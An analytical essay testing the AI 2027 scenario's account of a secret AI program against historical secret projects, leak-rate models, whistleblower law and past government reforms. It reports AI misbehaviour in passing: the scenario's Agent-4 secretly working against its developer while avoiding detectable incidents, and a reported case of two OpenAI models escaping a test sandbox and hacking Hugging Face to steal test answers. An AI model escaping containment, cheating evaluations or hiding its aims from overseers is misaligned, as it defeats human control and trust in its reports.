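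Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to put off. He paid for his own trips to military sites to look for extravagance, and he grew suspicious when the Army would not let him into the Tennessee site. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Stimson's deputy, Robert Patterson (1945), describes a meeting with Engel on February 24, 1945. Patterson warned of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress, where members had been hearing about the project from constituents. He told Engel and two colleagues that it was the country's most secret and most important project, and that he did not know its nature himself. Engel replied that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being.

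Stimson and one of Engel's senior colleagues had to promise Engel a visit before he agreed not to object on the House floor. In May, Groves guided Engel and four other House members around the Tennessee site for two days, and they came home ready to support the budget.

Engel got his visit because he could hold up the project's funding. A legislator who suspected OpenBrain of hiding something would not have that power, since the company is funded by revenue and investment. Its contract with the Department of Defense does need public money, but canceling it would not stop the research. The company would also have less reason to confide in congressional leaders, whom Roosevelt's officials briefed only when they needed a larger appropriation.

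People in Congress have told Edmondson that nobody could hide such a project today, because a member who learned of it would rush to tell the media. She is less sure, because in her experience most members receive briefings with little detail, and senior members of the intelligence and armed services committees tend to keep secrets. Some CIA activities still don't appear openly in spending bills.

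### Five other programs

Public-key cryptography allows two people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. James Ellis, who worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found another. GCHQ told its American counterpart but hid its role from the public for almost 28 years, until December 1997. The idea itself became public after only about six years, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published it independently in 1976. Three researchers at MIT arrived at Cocks's method a year later, and by the time GCHQ disclosed its work, the technique was protecting purchases on the internet.

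President Eisenhower approved the Corona spy satellites in 1958. They photographed the Soviet Union from orbit and dropped the film in capsules, which aircraft caught in midair. The government described the first launches as a scientific program called Discoverer. Soviet officials were complaining about espionage from space by the early 1960s, and in 1964 farmers in Venezuela found a capsule that had come down in the wrong place. In 1978, six years after the last Corona mission, Jimmy Carter became the first president to publicly confirm that the US had photographic spy satellites. Corona remained classified until 1995. For most of that time, the main secret was how much the pictures showed. Corona therefore resembles Agent-2 more closely than the atomic bomb does, because people who knew such a system existed could still badly misjudge its abilities.

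In 1978, Lockheed won the contract for the F-117, an attack aircraft that radar could barely detect. The Air Force flew it at night from a remote base in Nevada. In 1980, after leaks to the press, Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed that the US had developed stealth technology, and journalists wrote about a secret fighter in the following years. In 1986, a model-kit company sold a version with the wrong name and shape. One of the real aircraft crashed in a California forest the same year, and the Air Force closed off the area. The Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 in November 1988.

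The CIA commissioned a ship, the *Glomar Explorer*, to raise a Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. It used a private company as cover. The billionaire Howard Hughes lent his name, and the public was told that the ship would mine minerals from the seabed. Soviet crews watched the ship work in the summer of 1974 without realizing what it was doing. But burglars had broken into a Hughes office in Los Angeles that June, and the hunt for the stolen papers led reporters to the story. The *Los Angeles Times* printed a partly mistaken version in February 1975. The CIA's director, William Colby, persuaded several news organizations to hold the story, but the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast it in March. The CIA had recovered only part of the submarine, and it gave up its plan to go back for the rest.

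The Soviet Union founded Biopreparat in 1973, shortly after signing a treaty that banned biological weapons. It looked like a civilian drug and vaccine organization while it developed those weapons. Ken Alibek, once its deputy director, wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that it had more than 30,000 staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof of the program's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Alibek left for the US in 1992.

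| Program | Who worked on it | Who knew its purpose | How long the secret lasted | Which outsiders learned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 at the peak and perhaps 485,000 in all | Perhaps 1% of employees | Three years | The Soviet Union, through spies |
| British public-key cryptography | Three main inventors | A small circle at GCHQ and its US counterpart | About six years for the idea, almost 28 for GCHQ's role | Academics, who reinvented it |
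| Corona | Several large contractors; no reliable total | Cleared staff; no reliable total | 37 years for the program, a few for its general purpose | The Soviet Union and the press, in outline |
| F-117 | Probably thousands | Cleared staff, pilots and some legislators | Ten years, with rumors for most of them | The press |
| *Glomar Explorer* | Fewer than 200 on the ship, with many more ashore | The crew and cleared contractors; no reliable total | About five years | The press, after a burglary |
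| Biopreparat | More than 30,000 | Senior staff knew most; no reliable total | 16 years | British intelligence, from a defector |

All six programs stayed secret for longer than OpenBrain needs to keep its secrets. The table can't show whether secrets last longer when fewer people know them, because the figures for how many people knew are weak for every program except the Manhattan Project, and even its 1% is a guess.

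The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project well before Congress did. American agents had evidence of Soviet spying at Berkeley a year before Rayburn heard about the bomb. In AI 2027, Chinese agents likewise steal Agent-2 about eight months before members of Congress issue their first subpoenas. This order is to be expected, because a rival state pays people to look for the secret, while most legislators accept an assurance that they are better off not knowing. Officials who fear foreign spies also start to see legislators who might leak as a danger. Shapin adds that the Manhattan Project's leaders also worried about their budget, since politicians who knew of the bomb might have judged it a waste of money.

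Groves could believe that his silence was keeping the bomb from foreign powers. OpenBrain and the White House know by February 2027 that China has Agent-2, yet they still don't tell any legislators what it can do. From then on, their secrecy mainly protects them from rivals, voters and Congress.

### The programs nobody remembers

These six cases are famous partly because they stayed secret. Historians don't list a program among the great secrets if it leaks in its first month. In November 1949, while officials were still privately debating whether to build a hydrogen bomb, Senator Edwin Johnson talked about it on television, and within three months Truman had publicly announced a decision. The hydrogen bomb was as momentous as anything in the table, but few people would think of it as a secret program.

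The list is also biased in the other direction, because it can't include programs that are still secret. If Pasechnik had not defected, Biopreparat might have been missing from it for years longer. No one knows how many programs leaked early or remain secret, so the average of the six durations can't be used to estimate a new program's chances of staying secret. The cases do show that secrecy on this scale is possible, and they are more useful for comparing the conditions that helped or hurt each program's secrecy.

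### What an AI company in San Francisco would have

The war did more than anything else to keep the Manhattan Project secret. Workers kept quiet out of loyalty to soldiers, a reporter dropped a story at the House Speaker's request, and members of Congress accepted that they could not ask questions. AI 2027 replaces the war with a race against China, which persuades the President but not most of the public. By 1975, the press was much less willing to hold stories, and a personal appeal from the CIA's director kept it quiet for only a few weeks. A journalist with evidence about a private company's AI would have even less reason to wait.

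AI researchers in San Francisco also lack the isolation of Los Alamos and the F-117's base, which were remote and had guards at the gate. They live among their competitors' employees, which makes the gossip and job changes that Harms described hard to prevent.

Private companies did much of the work in most of the six programs. They built the F-117, Corona and the *Glomar Explorer*, and private contractors employed most of the Manhattan Project's workers. These companies all worked for the government, under security clearances and laws that made it a crime to talk. OpenBrain's clearance rule takes effect only in May 2027. Until then, it can dismiss or sue an employee who talks, but it can't count on the government to prosecute.

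Lockheed had only one possible buyer for the F-117, and GCHQ had nothing to sell, so neither lost money by keeping its work secret. OpenBrain does sell a product, but that product also gives it better cover than the CIA's invented mining business. The Army had to explain why it was clearing farmland at Hanford and hiring thousands of people, whereas OpenBrain has an obvious reason to need data centers, electricity and programmers. A data center looks the same from outside whether it is running Agent-1 for customers or Agent-3 for internal research.

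Compartments would work less well for OpenBrain than they did for Groves. A welder at Hanford could do the job without knowing about plutonium, but an engineer who uses Agent-2 every day can see how good it is, and restricting access to it would slow the company's research. That slowdown would shrink as AI takes over more of the work. Groves needed 125,000 people at once, but by the summer of 2027 OpenBrain's AI systems do most of its research. Unlike any of the six programs, the company could then shrink the group of humans who understand its newest system without losing much speed.

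A secret program can lose its advantage without a leak if others make the same discovery. Ellis and Cocks's work on public-key cryptography at GCHQ never leaked, but keeping it secret stopped mattering when other people had the same idea about six years later, in a field with few academic researchers. OpenBrain faces the same problem, but its competitors need only months to match its work.

An AI company has fewer of these advantages than any of the six programs did, but it needs to keep its secrets for far less time. The scenario's secrecy looks weakest in the months before the clearance rule.

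## Would the company's own staff expose the project sooner?

From January to October 2027, about 200 OpenBrain employees know what the company's newest systems can do, and none of them tells the public. The memo leaks nine months after the company decides to withhold Agent-2. Whether nine months is unrealistically long depends mostly on how likely each employee is to talk, which nobody has measured for an AI company. A simple model can show how high that likelihood would have to be to make an earlier leak probable.

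### 200 people for nine months

Suppose that N people know a secret and each leaks it an average of p times a year. Over t years, the group can expect Npt leaks. If people decide independently, the chance of at least one leak in that time is 1 − exp(−Npt). For 200 people over nine months, Nt is 150.

| Leak rate per person per year (p) | Chance of a leak in nine months, 200 insiders | Chance of a leak in nine months, 3,000 insiders |
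|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | 0.06% | 0.9% |
| 245 in a million | 3.6% | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 78% | Almost 100% |

With 200 insiders, a leak becomes more likely than not once p passes about 0.46% a year. With 3,000, the threshold is about 0.03%. *AI 2027* compares OpenBrain in early 2026 to a technology company of 3,000 people, most of whom would be outside the silo. Those outside don't know everything Agent-2 can do, but they work alongside people who use it, and some could tell a reporter that the company has something much better than what it sells. N therefore depends on which secret is leaked. Perhaps 3,000 people could reveal that a stronger system exists, but only about 200 could describe its full abilities.

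### Where four in a million comes from

The lowest rate in the table comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which set out to show that a huge conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed. Grimes started from three real scandals that insiders had exposed. The first was PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The third was misleading forensic work at the FBI's laboratory.

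For each scandal, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time it came out, and used that to estimate p, the chance that any one person would expose the secret in a given year. His estimates per million were about 4.1 for PRISM (30,000 people over six years), 4.2 for Tuskegee (6,700 people over 25 years) and 245 for the FBI scandal (500 people over six years). He used the lowest figure, to favor the conspirators, and still found that a hoax involving NASA's 411,000 workers would have had a 95% chance of coming out within 3.7 years.

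The paper miscalculated the chance of a leak when the number of conspirators falls over time, for example because they die. Grimes multiplied the current leak rate by all the time that had passed, so in his graphs the chance that the secret had already come out could go down, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, added up the changing rate over time instead, and said his conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number of conspirators. One critic replied in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* that the conclusions held only because he had tested no conspiracy long enough for deaths to matter.

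The correction makes no difference for a constant group of 200. Grimes's formula also differs from the simple model by using the chance that at least one person leaks in a year instead of the expected number of leaks. The two agree when leaks are rare, but at a rate of 1 in 100, his formula gives OpenBrain's silo a 48% chance of a leak in nine months, while the simple model gives 78%.

Grimes's data are a bigger problem than his formula. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes sampled only exposed conspiracies, and that nobody can count the ones still secret. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to judging all toupees by the bad ones, since nobody notices the good ones. This bias makes his estimated rates of exposure too high.

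Hagen's other objection, which he shares with the philosopher M Dentith, is that Grimes counted everyone who worked at an agency, although most of them probably had no idea what was going on. This implies that his rates are too low, though he chose the larger count deliberately, to get a minimum. If we count only the 28 hair analysts at the center of the FBI scandal, p rises from 245 in a million to about 0.4%, and the chance of a leak from OpenBrain's silo rises from 3.6% to 46%. Grimes had a reason to count more people, since the whistleblower, Frederic Whitehurst, exposed problems across the whole laboratory. The PRISM estimate is even more sensitive to the number of people counted. If only 25 people at the NSA had been able to expose the program, Grimes's method would put OpenBrain's chance of a leak at about 50%.

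Four in a million is therefore a lower bound for p, and probably far below the real rate at any company. It also covers only leaks that end a secret, and most leaks don't. The Manhattan Project had 1,500 recorded leaks, none of which revealed the bomb to the public. Even if its workforce had been at its peak throughout, that would be about four leaks per 1,000 workers a year, roughly a thousand times Grimes's lowest rate.

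### What would make someone talk?

Grimes assumes that if a secret has held so far, a leak is as likely this week as in any other. He calls this process "memoryless" in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that uses the corrected formula. The assumption may be reasonable for a fraud that continues for decades, but it doesn't fit OpenBrain. From January to August, its insiders are mainly protecting a trade secret, and few people would risk their careers to reveal that their employer has a better product. In September they get evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company, and the leak follows about a month later.

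A leak within that month would be 50% likely if each of the 200 insiders had only about a 0.35% chance of talking. If only the ten alignment researchers would consider it, each would need about a 7% chance. That doesn't seem high for people who think their company may be about to lose control of its AI. So the memo leak isn't late if we count from the warning signs, and it is quick compared with Grimes's cases. Whitehurst sent his superiors several hundred letters between 1992 and 1997 before the scandal came out. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, went to the press after managers failed to take his concerns seriously.

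AI researchers also have different reasons to talk or keep quiet than the government employees in these cases. They can usually find another job quickly, and many worry about the technology they are building. But they often own shares that would lose value in a scandal, and they may think that exposing their employer would just help a less careful rival. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar point from outside experts, that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious competitors. OpenBrain's leaders use the same argument about China to justify keeping Agent-4.

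### What AI company staff have revealed

OpenAI once gave its staff a strong financial reason to keep quiet. It asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024, and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Vox reported the terms that May, and within days OpenAI said it would not enforce them. Many people had seen these few secret lines of contract, which by then had bound some former employees for more than a year.

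In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The website AI for Less Suffering lists the four commitments they wanted from companies:

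- no agreements that ban criticism about risks
- an anonymous way to report concerns internally
- a culture that allows employees to criticize the company to regulators and the public
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The letter didn't reveal anything about a particular model. It was a request for permission to speak.

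Staff have been more forceful when defending their leaders or objecting to a government's demands. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit after the board fired Sam Altman, and he was back within five days, so it is easy to believe that protests would save the job of OpenBrain's chief executive. In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. They wrote that the Pentagon was pressing their employers to accept what Anthropic had refused, according to Awesome Capital's *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They spoke up during the negotiations, much earlier than anyone outside OpenBrain learns of its dealings with the White House.

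The largest staff petition, "Pacing the Frontier", came on July 28, 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories were particularly worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control them. A list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The total passed 1,200 by the next day.

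Company leaders supported the petition. Nolan reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that they did not yet ask any company to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman told reporters that the petition was "very important" and that OpenAI had helped with its language. The same week, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI's leading builders were coming to agree that a slowdown might soon be necessary. The petition showed outsiders how widespread the concern was but revealed no secrets. Even with their executives' support, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories did not want to be named.

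A week or so earlier, the public had learned about a dangerous unreleased model without a whistleblower. During an internal cybersecurity test, two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research prototype, broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the police. OpenAI took days to connect the attack with its own testing, and then disclosed what had happened. It said the prototype was never meant for release, so outsiders might not otherwise have heard of it. The simple leak model and Grimes's both leave out this route because they count only insiders who talk. In the scenario, Agent-4 is careful not to cause such an incident.

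The *Wall Street Journal*'s September 2026 story on GPT-6.1 Astra, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, by name on the model's poor test results. Ray reported OpenAI's confirmation the same day. The public therefore learned of the results from the company itself, before the planned October launch. An employee may have tipped off the newspaper first, but the story doesn't depend on a tip.

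Accidents count as leaks too. News of Claude Mythos Preview got out 30 days after Anthropic's staff got access to it, going by the date that Build Fast with AI gives. Assuming 3,000 people knew about the model, Grimes's method gives a leak rate of about 0.3% per person per year, nearly 700 times his lowest figure. This is a rough guess from one case, but at that rate, 3,000 OpenBrain employees would almost certainly reveal Agent-2's existence within nine months, and a group of 200 would have about a one-in-three chance of doing so.

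The scenario therefore seems to keep Agent-2's existence secret for too long, though it is more plausible that the system's capabilities would stay secret. No case in the record closely resembles an employee leaking a memo full of test results against the company's wishes, so October could even be early for such a leak.

### Clearances, firings and wiretaps

OpenBrain and the White House try to prevent leaks with the clearances and dismissals of May 2027 and the wiretaps of August.

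Firing a few people can have a large effect if they are the ones most likely to talk. Suppose 190 of the 200 insiders each leak at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, and the other ten at 1 in 10. The chance of a leak within nine months is 59%, but only 13% without those ten. However, the people fired still know what they knew, and they now have a grievance and less to lose. Grimes points out that removing conspirators quickly would probably cause panic and disunity among the rest, making each of them more likely to talk. OpenBrain also can't remove everyone who worries about safety, because it needs alignment researchers to check its systems, and those who remain write the September memo.

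The clearance requirement comes late and gives employees two months to comply, so much of the staff has no clearance to lose for the first half of 2027. The wiretaps catch a Chinese spy but don't stop the whistleblower two months later, and an employee could avoid discussing a memo on the phone by handing it over in person. These measures are also better at preventing leaks of trade secrets than leaks of evidence of serious danger, because such evidence may persuade a previously loyal employee that talking is worth the punishment.

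Automation would help OpenBrain more, because it reduces the number of people who need to know. By June, most of the company's human employees can no longer contribute usefully. If only 50 people had learned of the evidence against Agent-4, each would need about a 1.4% chance of talking in the next month for a leak to be as likely as not, four times the chance needed with 200 people. But everyone who worked with Agent-2 in January still knows about it in September, even if they have no work left to do. Employees whose work is about to disappear also have less of a career to protect, though they may still hold valuable shares.

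### Who can they legally tell?

US law gives an AI whistleblower more protection for talking to officials than for talking to reporters. The most relevant law, California's SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel inside the company.

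In OpenBrain's silo, about 50 of the 200 employees work on alignment, preparedness, security or monitoring, and most of them would probably qualify. The 140 capabilities researchers probably wouldn't. California also has a general law that protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the government, but training a misaligned AI and continuing to use it may not be illegal. The signatories of the 2024 letter raised this problem with general whistleblower laws. When SB 53 took effect, Congress had not passed a whistleblower law specifically for AI workers, although Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect employees who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations.

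None of these protections would clearly cover the scenario's whistleblower, who goes to the *New York Times*. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act allows people to disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but not to give them to a newspaper. If the government had also classified the work, the whistleblower could go to prison. A separate law protects employees of defense contractors who tell Congress or an inspector general about a substantial danger to public safety, but it is less certain to cover the flexible kind of agreement OpenBrain has with the Department of Defense.

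A cautious employee would therefore report to the government first. In the scenario, the White House is already OpenBrain's partner and knows more than any regulator. But California's attorney general is outside the silo and could start asking questions months before October. The scenario includes no such report, although making one would carry less legal risk than leaking the memo.

### Would anyone believe the whistleblower?

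Harms doubts that people would believe such a leak. Hagen, who isn't writing about AI, gives this doubt some support. He argues that confessions and leaks often fail to turn a suspicion into an accepted fact. One of his examples is Lloyd Jowers, who claimed to have played a small part in the killing of Martin Luther King Jr. and said government agencies were involved. A civil jury agreed, but the government dismissed the verdict and the press mostly ignored it. Hagen doesn't claim that Jowers was telling the truth. Some confessions are false, so people have good reason to be skeptical, but their skepticism also helps the guilty. He adds that an imperfectly kept secret may still serve its purpose if most of the people who matter either disbelieve the rumor or feel powerless to act on it.

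Documents make denial harder. The Tuskegee doctors had published their results in medical journals, so nobody could dispute what they had done once people paid attention. The OpenBrain memo is weaker evidence because, although it shows that some alignment researchers are worried, their findings are circumstantial and no outsider can run Agent-4 to check them. The company could also truthfully reply that its own experts disagree.

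A claim that an AI system is working against its makers would still surprise people less in 2027 than it would have a few years earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already published examples of their models deceiving people. Some politicians take those examples seriously. The lead sponsors of three state laws called recent misbehavior by AI agents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). But if companies regularly admit to such failures, the public may struggle to tell when one is much worse than the others. News reports can also blur the difference. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC11, 2026) presented the July petition as a demand to slow down now, which its signatories had not made.

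The scenario's whistleblower would be much more convincing if colleagues confirmed the story under their own names. Hundreds of AI workers signed the July petition, but their executives agreed with it, so it doesn't show how many would sign a public warning that their executives wanted to suppress.

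## What did governments do after secret programs were exposed?

The leak of the Agent-4 memo matters only if somebody then stops OpenBrain or changes what it does, and there is little time for that. The Oversight Committee votes within weeks, and *AI 2027* dates superintelligence in the race ending to December 2027, about two months after the leak. Four earlier cases in which the US government responded to exposed secret programs give an idea of how long that takes and how much of a program usually survives.

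### Who would control the bomb?

President Truman himself revealed the atomic bomb in August 1945, and the Smyth Report was published six days later. In its foreword, General Groves warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained further information without permission would face "severe penalties under the Espionage Act", according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from OSTI, the Department of Energy's information office.

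The War Department had also helped draft the May-Johnson bill, and on October 3 Truman urged Congress to pass it. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the bill would have given a new commission sole custody of atomic materials, plants and patents, and in some circumstances the President could have put military officers in charge of it. People who shared atomic information would have risked a $100,000 fine or five years in prison. Representative Andrew May, one of the sponsors, allowed a single day of hearings.

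Many of the scientists who had built the bomb were furious. Szilard, Condon and others went to Washington to lobby Congress, and they founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation supported them. Some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, according to TIME's *The Atomic Age*. May added a second day of hearings, and Truman withdrew his support for the bill. On December 20, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that put civilians in charge. The Senate approved it on June 1, 1946, and the House on July 20, according to Atomic Archive. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, almost a year after Hiroshima.

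The scientists won civilian control but lost most of the argument about secrecy. Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the classification system, concludes that the law tightened restrictions on sharing research. The museum's account claims the law relaxed them, but the law's text supports Quist. Congress created a category called Restricted Data, which covered nearly all information about atomic energy from the moment it was produced, even if a private citizen produced it. News of Soviet spying in early 1946 helped persuade legislators that existing law was too weak. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, late changes to the bill also added heavy punishments, including the death penalty for people who gave away secrets to harm the country.

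The US never stopped working on nuclear weapons. The military exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the Atomic Energy Act was still in Congress, and the US tested its first thermonuclear device in 1952. Congress had spent a year deciding who should control the bomb and had hardly considered whether to build more. The Oversight Committee in AI 2027 is likewise an answer to the question of who should control a powerful technology.

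### Four years to a surveillance law

On December 22, 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had been spying on antiwar activists in violation of its charter. President Ford set up a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller on January 4, hoping to head off an inquiry by Congress, according to Today in Civil Liberties History. But the Senate voted 82–4 on January 27 to create its own committee, led by Frank Church, and the House created another in February.

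The Church Committee found much more than Hersh had. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, the committee drew on about 800 interviews and 110,000 documents. Its staff, 150 people at the peak, uncovered two NSA programs that monitored messages entering and leaving the country and documented COINTELPRO, the FBI's campaign to disrupt political groups, whose targets included Martin Luther King Jr. Public hearings did not begin until September 1975, almost nine months after Hersh's story, and the final report, with 96 recommendations, came out in April 1976. By then the murder of a CIA station chief in Athens had drawn public attention away from the abuses.

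Ford issued the first binding rules in February 1976. His Executive Order 11905 banned political assassinations, as the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) notes. In May the Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee. The main law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), required the government to get warrants from a new secret court before wiretapping people in the US for national security. The House passed it 246–128 and the Senate 95–1, according to Maranzani at History.com. Carter signed it on October 25, 1978, 46 months after Hersh's story.

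A later *New York Times* article, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The New York Times, by James Risen and Eric Lichtblau*, reported that after the scandals the NSA adopted further rules of its own that "all but ended" its domestic spying. Those limits lasted more than two decades, until the attacks of September 11, 2001. Of the four cases, this one best supports the view that exposure leads to real reform.

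### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a research project at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to find terrorists by searching financial, medical, travel and communication records for patterns. The project had never been fully secret, but few people had heard of it before the *New York Times* wrote about it. EPIC's *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)* dates that coverage to November 2002. TIA's director, John Poindexter, had been President Reagan's national security adviser. A jury had convicted him over the Iran–Contra affair, but an appeals court reversed the verdict. With that director and that name, TIA "got nothing but bad press", according to IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA*.

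The Pentagon defended TIA as an experiment. In February 2003 Congress attached an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden to a large spending bill. Under the amendment, the programs would lose their money unless Congress received a detailed report by May 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, which puts their budget that year at $137.5 million. The Pentagon changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the name and delivered its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) on the deadline. In September Congress cut off the funding anyway and ordered that Poindexter's office "be terminated immediately".

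The same law let part of the project continue. Its text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), exempts "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for counterterrorism that a classified annex describes. Agencies could use these tools only abroad or against people who weren't US citizens. The reporter Shane Harris later obtained documents tracing the project's components, and he told Democracy Now! that the NSA had taken over several of them under new names. His article *TIA Lives On* reports that the central prototype was renamed "Basketball", which a Pentagon document describes in exactly the same words as the old TIA contract. Another component, Genoa II, became "Topsail".

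Wyden asked about this at a Senate hearing in February 2006. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the year before, said he would like to answer in closed session, according to SourceWatch's *Topsail*. Congress had closed the program publicly, but the public could not see what it had kept.

### The wiretaps and the phone records

After September 11, President Bush secretly let the NSA monitor the international calls and emails of people in the US without warrants. The agency monitored up to 500 people at a time. Vice President Cheney briefed the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees, and Senator John D. Rockefeller IV wrote to him in 2003 to express concern. An official who complained privately to someone in Congress, without result, told the *Times* that "people just looked the other way". The administration did respond to complaints from government lawyers and the judge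 who oversaw the FISA court, and in mid-2004 it suspended parts of the program and revised it.

Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, contacted the *New York Times* reporter Eric Lichtblau in the spring of 2004, and officials persuaded the paper's editors to drop the story shortly before that year's presidential election, according to HuffPost. Lichtblau's colleague James Risen then put the story in a book due out in January 2006. The *Times* published it on December 16, 2005. In The Seattle Times' *Timing, book raise questions* (2005), the *New York Times*' executive editor, Bill Keller, explains the decision by citing further reporting, including a fuller picture of officials' misgivings. He doesn't mention the book among his reasons.

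That delay of a little over a year is a reason to worry about relying on the press to expose OpenBrain. If the *Times* held the Agent-4 memo for as long, readers would see it around the end of 2028, a year after superintelligence and probably after the presidential election. The press would have less reason to hold back a private company's memo, but the White House in AI 2027 could argue, as Bush's officials did, that publication would help an enemy.

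Bush confirmed the wiretapping the next day and defended it. In January 2007 his administration put the program under orders from the FISA court, the first binding change. Congress passed a temporary law that August and a longer-lasting one in July 2008, 31 months after the exposure. Section 702 of the 2008 law lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their communications with Americans, without individual warrants. The FISA court approves the general procedures each year. The law also protected phone companies from lawsuits over their past help. It gave Americans abroad more protection than they'd had before, but it legalized much of what Bush had ordered in secret.

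The next exposure came on June 5, 2013, when the *Guardian* published the first of Edward Snowden's documents, a court order that made Verizon hand over records of its customers' calls every day. *USA Today* had reported in May 2006 that the NSA was collecting the phone records of tens of millions of Americans, and Congress had left the program alone. Phone companies had denied parts of that story, but nobody could deny the court order. Seven weeks after the *Guardian* article, the House came within 12 votes of cutting off money for the bulk collection. President Obama tightened the rules in January 2014, and in June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The legal authority for the program had just expired, which had given Congress a deadline.

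Many of Snowden's documents concerned Section 702, which Congress renewed in 2018 and 2024. The law expired in June 2026, but Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that existing court orders allow collection to continue until March 17, 2027. Companies must still hand over material until then (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Senator Mike Rounds has proposed renewing the law before the new Congress arrives by attaching it to the annual defense bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

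### Two months is very little time

In the table, a binding change is any law, presidential order, court order or amended contract that altered the terms on which a program ran. Months are counted from the date of exposure.

| Program | Exposed | First official response | First binding change | Main law | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | August 1945 | Smyth Report, with a warning against further disclosure | 12 months: Atomic Energy Act | 12 months: the same act | The weapons program and most of its secrecy |
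| Domestic spying by the CIA and others | December 1974 | Rockefeller Commission | 14 months: Ford's executive order | 46 months: FISA | The agencies, under closer oversight |
| Total Information Awareness | November 2002 | The Pentagon defends it as an experiment | 3 months: Wyden amendment | 11 months: funding ban | Several tools, in classified budgets |
| NSA wiretapping | December 2005 | Bush confirms and defends it | 13 months: court orders | 31 months: the 2008 law | Most of it, now legal |
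| NSA phone records | June 2013 | Officials confirm it and condemn the leak | 7 months: Obama's new rules | 24 months: USA Freedom Act | Section 702 and most other NSA programs |
| OpenBrain's Agent-4 (fictional) | October 2027 | The White House announces new oversight | Less than 1 month: amended contract | None before superintelligence | In the race ending, everything |

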